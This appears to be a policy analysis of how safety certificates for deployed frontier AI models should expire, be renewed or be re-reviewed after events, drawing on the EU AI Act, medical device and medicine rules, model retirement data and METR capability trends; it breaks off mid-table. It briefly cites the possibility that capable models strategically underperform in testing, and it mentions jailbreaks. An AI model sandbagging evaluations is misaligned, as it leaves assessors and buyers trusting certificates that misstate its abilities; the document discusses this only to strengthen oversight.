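# Expiry, renewal and event-triggered review of safety certificates for deployed frontier AI models

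## What a certificate asserts and why it goes out of date

A safety certificate is a dated statement by an assessor that a named model, system or organisation met stated requirements. Aircraft, medical devices and electrical goods have long had them. Some researchers, legislators and AI companies now want similar outside checks for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A model's certificate describes it as it was on one day, but people go on using the model for months while its developer alters it, attackers study it and testers improve their methods. Other industries deal with ageing certificates through expiry dates, renewal reviews and extra reviews triggered by particular events. These tools are largely untried for AI because mandatory certification of frontier models is still mostly a proposal.

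### What the assessor vouches for

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that EU law defines conformity assessment, the activity behind a certificate, as demonstrating whether "specified requirements" for a product, process, service, system, person or body have been met. An assessor therefore certifies that the thing assessed met a list of requirements somebody chose, not that it is safe in general.

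UL Solutions, an American product-testing company, already sells an AI safety certificate, and its contract is public. Under the *Service Terms* (2026), UL assesses one piece of software or other digital product against requirements that UL alone identifies, and it may write the criteria itself if none exist for that kind of product. The certificate does not cover a larger product that contains the certified one. The customer remains responsible for design and testing, and UL's liability is limited to the fees the customer paid.

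The certifying body, which EU law calls a notified body, carries out the assessment and issues the certificate. It is usually a private firm, and the company it assesses usually pays it. An accreditation body may check the certifying body's competence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the way it manages AI certified by Schellman, a firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Schellman's chief executive, whose firm sells assurance services, has since pointed out that a favourable report deserves suspicion if the assessor helped design the controls, and that customers may misread it if major risks fell outside its scope (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

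Most people who rely on a certificate cannot run the tests themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI developers, names businesses and government agencies deciding whether to adopt a system, investors, insurers, and adopters who may one day have to show that they took reasonable care. Few of them will ever see the developer's change log, and the badge they do see looks the same 400 days after it was issued as it did on the first day.

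A certificate's value also depends on how thoroughly the assessor investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At level one, the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level four, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and think levels three and four are not yet feasible.

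### Why a model's name is not enough

Several outside groups tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025, including two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists three forms of access that OpenAI gave outside testers: the ordinary interface with its safety filters on, an interface with the filters off, and a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The same request for help with a pathogen could get a different answer from each, though all three were called GPT-5. The testers also worked with early checkpoints, snapshots saved during training, so the model they tested may have differed from the one the public received.

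A useful certificate covers the deployed configuration, which is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, safeguards and form of access. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that good benchmark results for a model do not establish that a vehicle, drone or robot using it behaves correctly or fails safely. A similar doubt applies to a coding agent with permission to run commands on a company's servers. Brundage and colleagues would also audit the developer's whole organisation, since a model can do harm inside the company that built it even if it never reaches the public.

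However, a more precise certificate can go out of date sooner. A certificate for one exact configuration would be much more useful to a buyer than one for "the model", which would remain valid through every change of prompt. But the more specific certificate might stop matching the product the next time an engineer edits a filter.

### Four ways a certificate goes out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". This can have several causes, which are worth distinguishing because a different person is best placed to notice each one.

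The most obvious cause is a change in configuration. Suppose an assessor certifies a model that works in a chat window, and six weeks later the developer gives it a web browser and permission to run code. The model can now affect other people's computers in ways it couldn't before, even though its parameters haven't changed. The developer knows about this kind of change because it made the change, so the practical problems are getting the developer to report it and deciding which changes are large enough to matter.

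A certificate can go out of date because the world changes, even if the model does not. An assessor might confirm that a model's filters stop every known method of getting round them, and the following month someone might publish a new method that works. Or people might start asking a general chatbot for medical advice, which the certificate's tests may never have covered. The developer may learn of such problems no earlier than anyone else, and sometimes later than the attackers.

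A certificate can also go out of date because knowledge changes, in which case it may have been wrong from the start. Much depends on elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full capability through better prompts, tools or further training. An assessor may report that a model cannot plan a cyberattack, and a researcher with better tools may then get the same model to do it. Test questions may also turn out to have been in the model's training data, so that a good score measured memory. Brundage and colleagues also raise the possibility that more capable systems will strategically underperform in testing. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, which suggests that such discoveries will continue.

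Finally, the accepted standard can rise. The old certificate is still accurate about the old requirements, but it doesn't show whether the new ones are met. For example, Brundage and colleagues recommend assurance level one as a baseline for audits of frontier developers, but they want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach level two soon, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. Once buyers expect level two, a level-one result looks weak, even though the model is no worse. Under UL's contract, when UL revises its requirements, it sets a date by which the customer must stop using the certificate, and it may ask for a further assessment.

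### The means of response

Certification schemes have four basic ways to deal with these changes. An expiry date, after which the certificate lapses unless renewed, eventually catches every kind of change, including changes nobody noticed, but it misses whatever happens before that date. A scheduled audit catches slow drift in whatever the auditor examines but misses sudden changes between visits. A trigger is an event or measurement that requires an early review. It catches foreseen changes quickly but misses events that nobody thought to define or nobody reported. The fourth is a power to act on what a review finds, for instance by suspending the certificate or ordering a fix. This power doesn't detect changes, but it attaches consequences to the other three methods. It has no effect on copies of a model that are already beyond the holder's reach.

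UL's contract, for example, contains all four. The certificate expires automatically after three years. UL schedules a yearly surveillance audit, which is a partial check between full assessments. The customer must notify UL of any change to the product, and also if it learns that the product could create a substantial hazard to users. UL can withdraw the certificate early on listed grounds, including a failed audit or an unreported modification.

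UL's scheme also has weaknesses. The triggers depend almost entirely on the customer's own reports. Surveillance is meant to confirm that the customer has adequate processes for staying in conformity, which is less demanding than repeating the tests. The customer promises to take corrective action in the interest of public safety, but UL's sanction is to withdraw the certificate and its mark, and the product can stay on sale without them. A three-year term may also suit a building controller much better than a model whose developer changes it every few weeks.

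Brundage and colleagues propose matching the type of review to how fast its subject changes. Slow-moving things such as governance and safety culture would get periodic deep assessments, new releases and serious incidents would trigger reviews, and continuous automated monitoring would cover the parts that change fastest. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key one failed. This is still a proposal, and it goes well beyond anything in UL's contract.

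### What exists in December 2026

No frontier model appears to hold a third-party safety certificate, though the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's published list of credentials for its commercial products covers information security, health-data privacy and AI management, but not the safety of any particular Claude model. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists security and privacy frameworks for each product. The first certificates that UL Solutions (2026) announced under UL 3115, its AI safety programme, went to an energy management system and a smart-building platform. This evidence covers only American and European practice, so there could be an exception under a Chinese or South Korean scheme.

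The closest thing to a certificate for a deployed configuration is one for products built on top of frontier models. AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025), an entry for a maker of customer-service agents, AIUC-1 applies to a specific AI system or product and involves simulated attacks every quarter and a yearly review of controls. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* reports that the coding assistant Cursor is also certified. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

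The leading companies hold certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which certifying bodies maintain through repeat audits. CEPA, a policy research centre, names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders. OpenAI's own July 2026 list shows no such certificate, perhaps because it came later or because the list is on a page about security and privacy. The standard concerns the organisation, requiring it to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions and respond to problems. CEPA says a certificate does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Claude, and UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) disclaim any guarantee about the performance or outcomes of any AI system. A certificate's scope can also be narrow. The one Microsoft describes covers its management of risks in Microsoft 365 Copilot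 and Copilot Chat.

EU certificates for high-risk AI systems differ in having a legal basis. The AI Act requires conformity assessment only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those with certain uses in hiring or education, or safety components in some regulated products. A general-purpose model is not classed as high-risk merely because it is powerful. Even high-risk systems often have no outside assessor. Jacobs and colleagues explain that providers in education, employment and law enforcement assess their own systems, while providers of biometric systems may do so if they fully apply the recognised standards. When a notified body does issue a certificate, Article 44 of the Act limits how long it is valid. CEPA notes that the EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

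For the general-purpose models themselves, the EU relies on documents and enforcement powers. Developers that sign its Code of Practice, a voluntary route to showing compliance with the Act, write a Model Report on the risks of each covered model, send it to the Commission's AI Office and keep it up to date. Because the developer writes the report, even where outside evaluators contribute, it is closer to a declaration than a certificate. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documentation, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*), but none of these steps produces a certificate.

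Brundage and colleagues report that government testing by CAISI and AISI before release identified safety issues, which developers then fixed. But this testing is voluntary in both the United States and Britain. The American version is based on a June 2026 order that provides for up to a month of federal vetting (Newsday, 2026). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that AISI is not a regulator and lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's framework.

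American states have moved furthest towards compulsory outside checks. California's SB 53 makes frontier developers disclose their risk practices and lets government bodies verify those disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach a first step. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Illinois has enacted a requirement for annual independent audits of frontier developers, and that California has passed two further laws to set standards for AI auditors and to register them. The Illinois audit is the closest the law has come to a recurring third-party assessment, but it covers the developer rather than a deployed configuration.

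The only federal arrangement is a voluntary accord of 29 September 2026, in which the White House and leading AI companies agreed that developers should bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess their safeguards. Desai complains that the text never defines who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. A body that might settle these questions is still under discussion. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry standards organisation that would test advanced models before deployment.

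## Expiry dates

UL Solutions' AI safety certificate ends automatically after three years, even if nobody has found a fault in the product. Until then, anyone who wants UL to withdraw the certificate has to give a reason. Once it expires, the burden of proof moves to the company that sells the product, which has to give UL a reason to issue another certificate even if the product hasn't changed.

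### Why the burden of proof matters

The burden of proof matters because assessors are often unsure. Suppose a certifying body will suspend a certificate only if it is at least 80% confident that the model fails the requirements, and will extend one only if it is at least 80% confident that the model meets them. Two years into a four-year certificate, someone publishes a new way to bypass the model's filters, and the body now thinks there is about a 50% chance that the model still meets the requirements. It has to leave the certificate in force, but if it is still as unsure when the four years end, it has to refuse the extension.

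An expiry date makes little difference to a model that clearly passes or fails, but it determines the outcome in doubtful cases. Frontier models probably produce many doubtful cases, because better elicitation might always reveal a capability the assessor missed.

The developer holding the certificate also has most of the evidence, including the change log, records of misuse and the results of its own tests. An outsider who wants to prove that the certificate should end needs access to this material. Once the certificate expires, the developer has to share some of this evidence to get a new one.

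The objection to a strict expiry date is that a holder can fail to prove its case for reasons unrelated to safety. The assessor may be fully booked, or a small company may be unable to pay for the tests. The expiry date then removes a sound product along with the unsound ones. How much this matters depends on how well people can manage without the product. An office can usually manage for a month without a chatbot, but a surgeon who needs a particular heart valve may have no substitute.

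Certification schemes differ in what happens to a certificate if nobody acts. With a hard expiry date, the certificate lapses. With a review date, the certifying body is supposed to review the certificate by that date, but the certificate remains valid unless the body finds a failure, even if the review is missed. With neither, the certificate stands until somebody acts, and readers have to judge from its age how far to trust it.

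A review date can work almost like a hard expiry date if the holder must submit fresh evidence by then or lose the certificate. Without that rule, the assessor must review the certificate, but the burden of proof does not shift to the holder.

### Article 44 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses hard expiry. According to *Article 44*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act help desk, a certificate from a notified body can last at most five years for AI systems covered by Annex I of the Act and four years for those covered by Annex III. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on machinery, toys and medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometric identification, hiring and education. A notified body can issue a certificate for a shorter period.

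The provider can ask for an extension of up to the same length, and the notified body grants it based on a re-assessment under the normal procedures. The article does not limit the number of extensions.

It also covers supplements, which a notified body adds to a certificate when it approves a change to the system. A supplement is valid only as long as the main certificate. If a body certified a face-recognition system for four years in January 2028 and approved a new version by supplement in November 2031, both the certificate and the supplement would expire in January 2032. A provider therefore cannot postpone the full re-assessment by collecting supplements.

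The Act puts the burden of proof on the notified body when a certificate is ended early and on the provider when it is extended. To end a certificate early, the body must find that the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, take proportionality into account and give reasons. If the provider does not fix the fault by a deadline the body sets, the body suspends, withdraws or restricts the certificate, and the provider can appeal. To extend a certificate, the provider must request an extension and pass a reassessment. If it makes no request, the certificate expires even if no one has found a fault in the system.

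None of this has been tested in practice. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A four-year certificate starting on 2 December 2027 would expire in December 2031. Few Annex III systems will have a certificate, since most of their providers are allowed to assess themselves. Medical devices provide better evidence of how expiry dates work.

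### How the EU's device certificates outlived their dates

EU law sorts medical devices, from sticking plasters to pacemakers, into four classes by risk. For all but the simplest products, a notified body must carry out an assessment before the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it. The body's certificate lasts up to five years, after which the manufacturer must get it renewed.

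In 2017 the EU tightened these rules after several scandals, including one over faulty breast implants from the French company PIP. It adopted one regulation, the MDR, for medical devices and another, the IVDR, for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood. Both required better clinical evidence and applied to devices already on sale as well as new ones, so manufacturers needed new certificates even for products they had sold for years.

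The notified bodies needed new approval too, and very few had it when the regulations took effect in May 2021 and May 2022. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports that 51 had approval under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR by December 2025. Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies, or about 750 for each MDR body, though some make only low-risk devices that need no outside assessor. The Commission also blames manufacturers, many of whom were not ready.

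The EU responded by moving the deadlines. In 2020, because of the pandemic, it delayed the start of the MDR by a year. In early 2022 it lengthened the transition period for diagnostics. In 2023 it did the same for other devices, which had faced a deadline of May 2024, and in 2024 it extended the period for diagnostics again. *Cost savings* (2025), a European Commission staff paper, says the transition now ends in December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones. Diagnostics have the same two dates, plus December 2029 for lower-risk tests.

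The 2023 extension also kept certificates valid past the expiry dates printed on them. A five-year certificate from June 2017 could remain valid until the end of 2027 or 2028, more than ten years after a notified body signed it. To qualify, the manufacturer had to apply for a new assessment by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by September 2024, and it could not significantly change the device's design or purpose in the meantime.

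The backlog arose mainly because the EU changed the requirements for a whole industry at once while it was also re-approving the assessors. Routine renewals of five-year certificates added to it, because the same assessors had to handle both renewals and first assessments under the new rules. A certificate that a notified body issued on the MDR's first day, in May 2021, reached its five-year limit in May 2026, when manufacturers of older devices were still waiting for their first assessment.

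### The proposal to drop the five-year limit

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing the five-year limit, calling the repeated extensions a short-term solution that could not solve the underlying problems. According to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, certificates would normally have no end date. A notified body could still set one if it had good grounds, and Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* gives conditional approvals as an example. If the body set no end date, it would carry out periodic reviews according to risk. It would keep its powers to suspend or withdraw a certificate or to limit what the device may be used for.

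Under the present rules, a manufacturer loses its certificate after five years unless it can show that its device still meets the requirements. The proposal would instead require the notified body to show that the device does not meet them, however old the certificate is.

Manufacturers support this. Their trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), calls the fixed five-year cycle an artificial bottleneck. Its members pay for recertification, so their opposition is unsurprising, but they have a point about how scarce assessors spend their time. Recertifying a suture that has not changed in twenty years takes up hours that an assessor could spend on a new implant. The Commission adds that high costs may lead companies, especially small ones, to stop making certain devices, and strict certification does not help patients who can no longer get them.

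The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) puts the expected savings at €3.3 billion a year. That figure covers the whole package, which also changes the rules on clinical evidence, reporting and fees, so it is weak evidence of what expiry dates cost.

In *Revision of the EU medical devices regulations* (2026), BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, argues against removing the default limit because problems would be more likely to go unnoticed. It also says the proposal does not make clear how often the new reviews should happen or what they should involve. In a shorter paper, BEUC (2026) warns against relying too heavily on checks after sale, which are less thorough than a full re-assessment.

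The Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026) has a related worry. It notes that reviews are to be "proportionate to the risk" and expects notified bodies to interpret this inconsistently, so that one might insist on a full review every 12 months and another every 24. This seems right, and the inconsistency would give manufacturers a reason to choose the less strict body. CED also fears, less convincingly, that without an expiry date a notified body that found a minor fault might suspend the certificate at once, causing sudden shortages. But notified bodies can already suspend a certificate mid-term, and a rule that gives the manufacturer time to fix the fault, like the one in Article 44, would deal with the problem.

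A better reason for caution is that the proposal would weaken several other checks at the same time. The UK government's summary lists them:

- Surveillance audits could take place every two years instead of every year if no safety issues had come up, and some could be remote.
- Unannounced audits, now required once in each certification cycle, would happen only when there was a specific cause.
- Manufacturers of higher-risk devices would update their safety reports every two years after the first, instead of annually.
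- The notified bodies themselves would no longer face a full reassessment every five years, although a joint team would monitor them at least every two years.

Each of these changes may be reasonable by itself. But the argument for open-ended certificates depends on somebody noticing when a device stops meeting the requirements, and the periodic reviews would draw on data that the manufacturer collects. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a June progress report, records that several national governments support the aims but are cautious about the combined effect of the changes.

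The disagreement would be much easier to settle if we knew what share of unsafe devices are caught by recertification and would have been missed by routine surveillance. If that share is close to zero, the five-year limit costs a great deal and achieves little. BEUC argues that problems could be missed but gives no such figure. The Commission evaluated the existing law and estimated the savings, but did not prepare a formal impact assessment because, it said, the main features of the system would stay the same. The S&D Group, the centre-left group in the European Parliament, had earlier opposed calls from its centre-right rivals to abolish recertification "without proper assessment", and had wanted a thorough impact assessment before any revision.

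BEUC also offers a compromise. Certificates would at first last up to five years, as now. If the device then passed one re-assessment, its certificate could become open-ended, unless the notified body had good reasons to set another limit. This would keep the re-assessment when it is likely to be most useful, since five years on the market provide far more evidence about a new device than was available at its first assessment. Notified bodies would also avoid having to re-examine the same device, such as a suture, every five years indefinitely.

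The five-year limit was still law in early December 2026. The Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December, according to the TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies. The association complained that the reform would mean fewer independent checks, which some of its members sell. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The full Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027. The national governments had not agreed on a common position by June, and the UK government expected final adoption in the second quarter of 2027.

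Great Britain is keeping a five-year maximum for certificates under its own UKCA mark for now, and its regulator is considering whether to follow the EU. Since Britain also accepts CE-marked devices until June 2030, a British hospital could have two similar scanners, only one of which has a certificate that expires.

A medical device that contains AI could face a similar mismatch inside the EU. The Commission's proposed device reform would take medical devices out of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. BEUC says legislators rejected that idea in the Digital Omnibus negotiations, but the Council's report shows that several governments still like it. If the reform passes but devices stay under the AI Act, the same product's certification might have no end date under device law and a five-year maximum under the AI Act.

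### Medicines and microchips

BEUC's compromise for devices is close to the rule the EU has used for medicines. A marketing authorisation, the permission to sell a medicine, is valid for five years. The company then applies for renewal, and the regulator weighs the medicine's benefits against its risks again, using everything learned since approval. Once renewed, the authorisation normally has no end date, though the regulator can require one more five-year renewal if safety data justify it. Medicines approved on incomplete evidence get a conditional authorisation, which lasts one year at a time.

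The EU is moving away from even the single renewal. The Commission's April 2023 draft of its pharmaceutical reform would make ordinary authorisations open-ended from the start and allow a five-year limit only on justified safety grounds. Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026) reports that the Parliament approved the reform on 25 November 2026.

For medicines, the move to open-ended authorisation is a modest change, because regulators collect reports of side effects throughout a product's life and can act on them at any time. A renewal that mostly reviews data they already have adds little. Frontier AI has no comparable reporting system, so a regulator that copied open-ended authorisation alone would lack the monitoring that makes renewal less necessary. The one-year conditional authorisation seems a better model for AI, because it is designed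 for products with incomplete evidence, and the evidence on frontier models is normally incomplete.

PSA Certified, a security scheme for chips and connected devices, has never relied on expiry dates. Its certificates give the date of the evaluation and the exact hardware and software versions. PSA Certified's *Certificate Validity* says that confidence in a certificate diminishes with time and leaves readers to take this into account. The scheme recommends that holders consider renewal every year. It also calls for developers to review a certificate if they change the design in a way that could affect security, and to do so urgently if they learn of a serious vulnerability. A testing laboratory should contact the developer around the second anniversary to find out whether the certificate needs renewing.

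Omitting an expiry date is honest, since "valid until 2028" would suggest that security lasts until a known date. It also avoids a queue at the laboratories. But a developer can ignore all of the recommendations and still keep its certificate. The reader has to work out how much a two-year-old evaluation is still worth.

An engineer choosing a chip for a door lock may be able to judge whether an old certificate still applies by comparing version numbers and looking up known vulnerabilities. A school choosing an AI tutor would find this much harder. The version number may not change when the developer edits a filter, and a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) may not appear in any database the school would think to check. An AI certificate without an end date would leave the judgement to the people who know least about the system.

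### When a queue makes an expiry date nominal

An expiry date has force only if the certificate really lapses when the holder fails to renew it, and this depends partly on arithmetic. If N certificates are in force, each lasts T years and holders apply for A new ones a year, assessors face about A + N/T assessments a year. If they can complete only C of them, the backlog grows by A + N/T − C every year. Halving T doubles the number of renewals. With 60 certified configurations and a four-year term, assessors would have 15 renewals a year; with a six-month term they would have 120. (These numbers are invented, and the right length of the term is a separate question.)

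The formula assumes that renewals arrive evenly, but when a law first takes effect or changes its requirements, every holder needs an assessment at about the same time. That is roughly what happened with devices, and it could easily happen with frontier AI if a government made certificates compulsory on a single date. There are few frontier developers, but also few people who can test their models well, and some of those people work for the developers. A government could spread out the renewals by giving the first certificates terms of different lengths.

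Once a queue forms, the authorities must choose between letting certificates lapse and extending them. The EU extended them, which is hard to fault when the alternative was letting pacemakers disappear from hospitals. But each extension made the next deadline less believable. A manufacturer that expects another extension has less reason to pay for an early assessment, and if enough manufacturers wait, the queue at the next deadline will be as long as before.

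The EU's conditions required manufacturers to apply and sign an agreement with a notified body, so the deadline still forced them to begin the process, but it did not guarantee that anyone had re-examined the device. A buyer who saw a valid certificate in 2026 could not tell from that alone whether the last full assessment was one year old or nine. A public register could at least mark such certificates as awaiting assessment, and a time limit on that status would prevent a temporary extension from becoming permanent.

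In one respect, the authorities should find it easier to let a certificate lapse for a frontier model than for a medical device, because a business can often switch to a rival model or an older version in days, whereas a clinic may need months to replace a scanner. But thousands of other products may depend on one popular model, and their makers would all complain at once. If the certificate is voluntary, the model can stay on sale without it, which avoids this problem but also means that expiry puts less pressure on the developer. The expiry of a compulsory certificate puts real pressure on the developer, but also on the regulator to grant an extension.

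An expiry date is most useful when assessors can finish their work in time and the product has substitutes. It then guarantees that someone outside the company will re-examine the model without first having to prove that something is wrong. If assessors cannot keep up, the date mostly shows when the company was supposed to join the queue for reassessment.

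## Validity periods and the pace of model releases

The AI Act lets a certificate for a high-risk use such as hiring last up to four years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely keep a general-purpose model in service for two years, so most of their models would be retired before a four-year certificate expired. A sensible validity period accounts for how long models stay in use and how much can go wrong unnoticed in that time.

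### How long models stay in service

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the date each retired Claude model stopped working, and most of the models' names include an approximate release date. For example, claude-opus-4-1-20250805 stopped working on 5 August 2026, a year after the date in its name. OpenAI names many of its models in the same way, and Google publishes both release and retirement dates for the models it sells through its cloud business.

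The table covers 38 general-purpose models that the three companies had retired, or had set a date for retiring, by early December 2026. It leaves out previews and models that handle only images or speech.

| Company | Models counted | Shortest life | Median life | Longest life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | 12 months (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1) | 14 months | 25 months (Claude 3 Haiku) |
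| OpenAI | 13 | 12 months (GPT-5.4 nano) | 18 months | 30 months (GPT-4o mini) |
| Google | 13 | 2 months (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 12 months | 17 months (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The median life of all 38 models is about 15 months, though this figure is rough. The date in a model's name can be a little earlier than its public release, which makes some lives look longer than they were. But the table includes only models with a known end date, so it misses recent models that may turn out to last. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025, and Anthropic has not yet announced a retirement date for it.

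A six-month certificate would expire during the life of 36 of the 38 models, and the median model would need two renewals. The same 36 models would reach the expiry date of a one-year certificate, but six would leave service that day and ten more within the next three months. Their developers would have to pay for a renewal that allowed little or no extra use, and many would presumably retire the model instead. None of the 38 stays in service for close to four years, so a four-year certificate would end only when the model was retired, and until then only event-triggered reviews and audits could catch a problem.

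Companies also retire models for reasons unrelated to whether their certificates are still accurate. Anthropic, for example, says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. A model can therefore be retired while its certificate is still accurate, and customer demand can keep a model on sale even if its certificate is doubtful.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised versions, but as little as two weeks for previews, and it reserves the right to move faster when safety or compliance requires it. Short certificates would make these promises harder to keep. If a model's certificate lasted six months and the model had to leave the market when it lapsed, OpenAI could give six months' notice only by announcing the retirement on the day the certificate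 was issued. An assessor would need to finish a renewal review months before the expiry date, or customers would need a grace period.

A rule that exempted previews because companies present them as temporary would have missed Gemini 3 Pro. Google introduced it in November 2025 as its state-of-the-art reasoning model and sold it only as a preview, then shut it down less than four months later and sent its users to another preview. Some previews last much longer. OpenAI scheduled its March 2025 preview of a model that operates computers to shut down in July 2026, after 16 months, according to *Deprecation notice*, a post on the company's developer forum.

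### What remains in use after retirement

Retirement usually ends access through the developer's own service, but people can also reach models in other ways. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed Claude service have their own retirement schedules, so a Claude model can still run there after Anthropic retires it from its own platform. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. Retirement information may differ even within one company. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer on Google's developer forum pointed out that one Google platform listed a retirement date of 20 October 2026 while another listed none.

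Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, have no retirement date. The developer can stop offering the download, but copies keep working on other people's machines and are nearly impossible to recall. Anthropic keeps its models closed, but has promised to preserve the weights of retired ones and hopes to make past models publicly available again. If it does, a model could return years after its last safety assessment.

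An expiry date set years ahead matters more in these cases than for a flagship model on its developer's own platform. A hospital running a downloaded model on its own servers might well keep it for four years. It would also have the least contact with the developer, so it would be among the last to hear of a newly discovered flaw.

Some older products have code that still requests a particular model by name. When Anthropic retires a model, requests for it fail and the customer finds out at once. Google has recently redirected requests for some retired models to newer ones instead. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and on 8 October it began sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026), an article on a news site for developers, reports that Google planned to do the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1 December.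 As recently as September, Google had told existing users that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would run until further notice.

Firerun complains that an error would at least be noticed, whereas a rerouted request returns a normal-looking answer from a different model. A school's app could therefore keep requesting a certified model by name and receive answers from a model nobody had assessed. Mobile apps are especially exposed because the old name stays in the app until each user installs an update. A certificate that named an exact version could state that it lapses for any request the developer reroutes to another model, but somebody would still have to tell the school about the change.

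### How far the frontier moves

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do without help, publishes the best-known measure of how quickly the most capable models are improving. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

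In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon of the leading public models was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for T months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(T/3.6), which is about 3 in six months, 10 in a year and 10,000 in four years. Over the 15 months that a typical model stays in service, the horizon would grow about 18-fold.

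The four-year figure is implausible as a forecast. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours, and 10,000 times that is more than a century of full-time work. But the calculation shows how little anyone signing a four-year certificate can know about what conditions will be like when it expires.

The growth rate seems fairly solid. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If the 3.6-month doubling time is off by up to 10%, horizons would grow between 8-fold and 13-fold in a year. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also change if METR used stronger people on the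 harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

The tenfold yearly increase in capability describes the newest models, not a model that has already been certified. A model with a two-hour horizon in January will still have roughly a two-hour horizon in December, unless somebody finds a better way of running it. Newer models can still affect an older model's certificate. Attackers can use them to search for ways past the older model's filters. But the older model also adds less to the total danger once people can easily get a stronger one, so its certificate may matter less. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier only if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under that definition, many models would stop being frontier models shortly before they were retired.

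The tests also become outdated. In May 2026 METR warned that its task collection could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and by November it needed new, harder tasks. If an assessor renewed a certificate by repeating last year's tests, every new model might pass them all, and the assessor would learn little about how the models differ. METR also says it needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate one model and cannot cover every notable release.

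### A simple rule for the interval between reviews

A small calculation with invented numbers helps illustrate how often a model should be reassessed.

Suppose events that undermine a certificate, such as a new jailbreak or an unreported change of tools, happen λ times a year, and triggers catch a share q of them immediately. The remaining (1−q)λ events a year go unnoticed until the next full review, which happens every T years and finds all of them. The number of undetected events therefore grows from zero just after a review to (1−q)λT just before the next one, and averages (1−q)λT/2.

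If each review costs c and each undetected event does harm h per year, the total yearly cost is

c/T + h(1−q)λT/2.

More frequent reviews raise the first term and lower the second. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the interval with the lowest total cost:

T = √(2c / (h(1−q)λ)).

With c = 1, h = 2 and λ = 4, the best interval is six months without triggers (q = 0) and one year if triggers catch three-quarters of the events (q = 0.75). The total yearly costs for three intervals are as follows.

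| Interval | No triggers | Triggers catch 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 2.5 |
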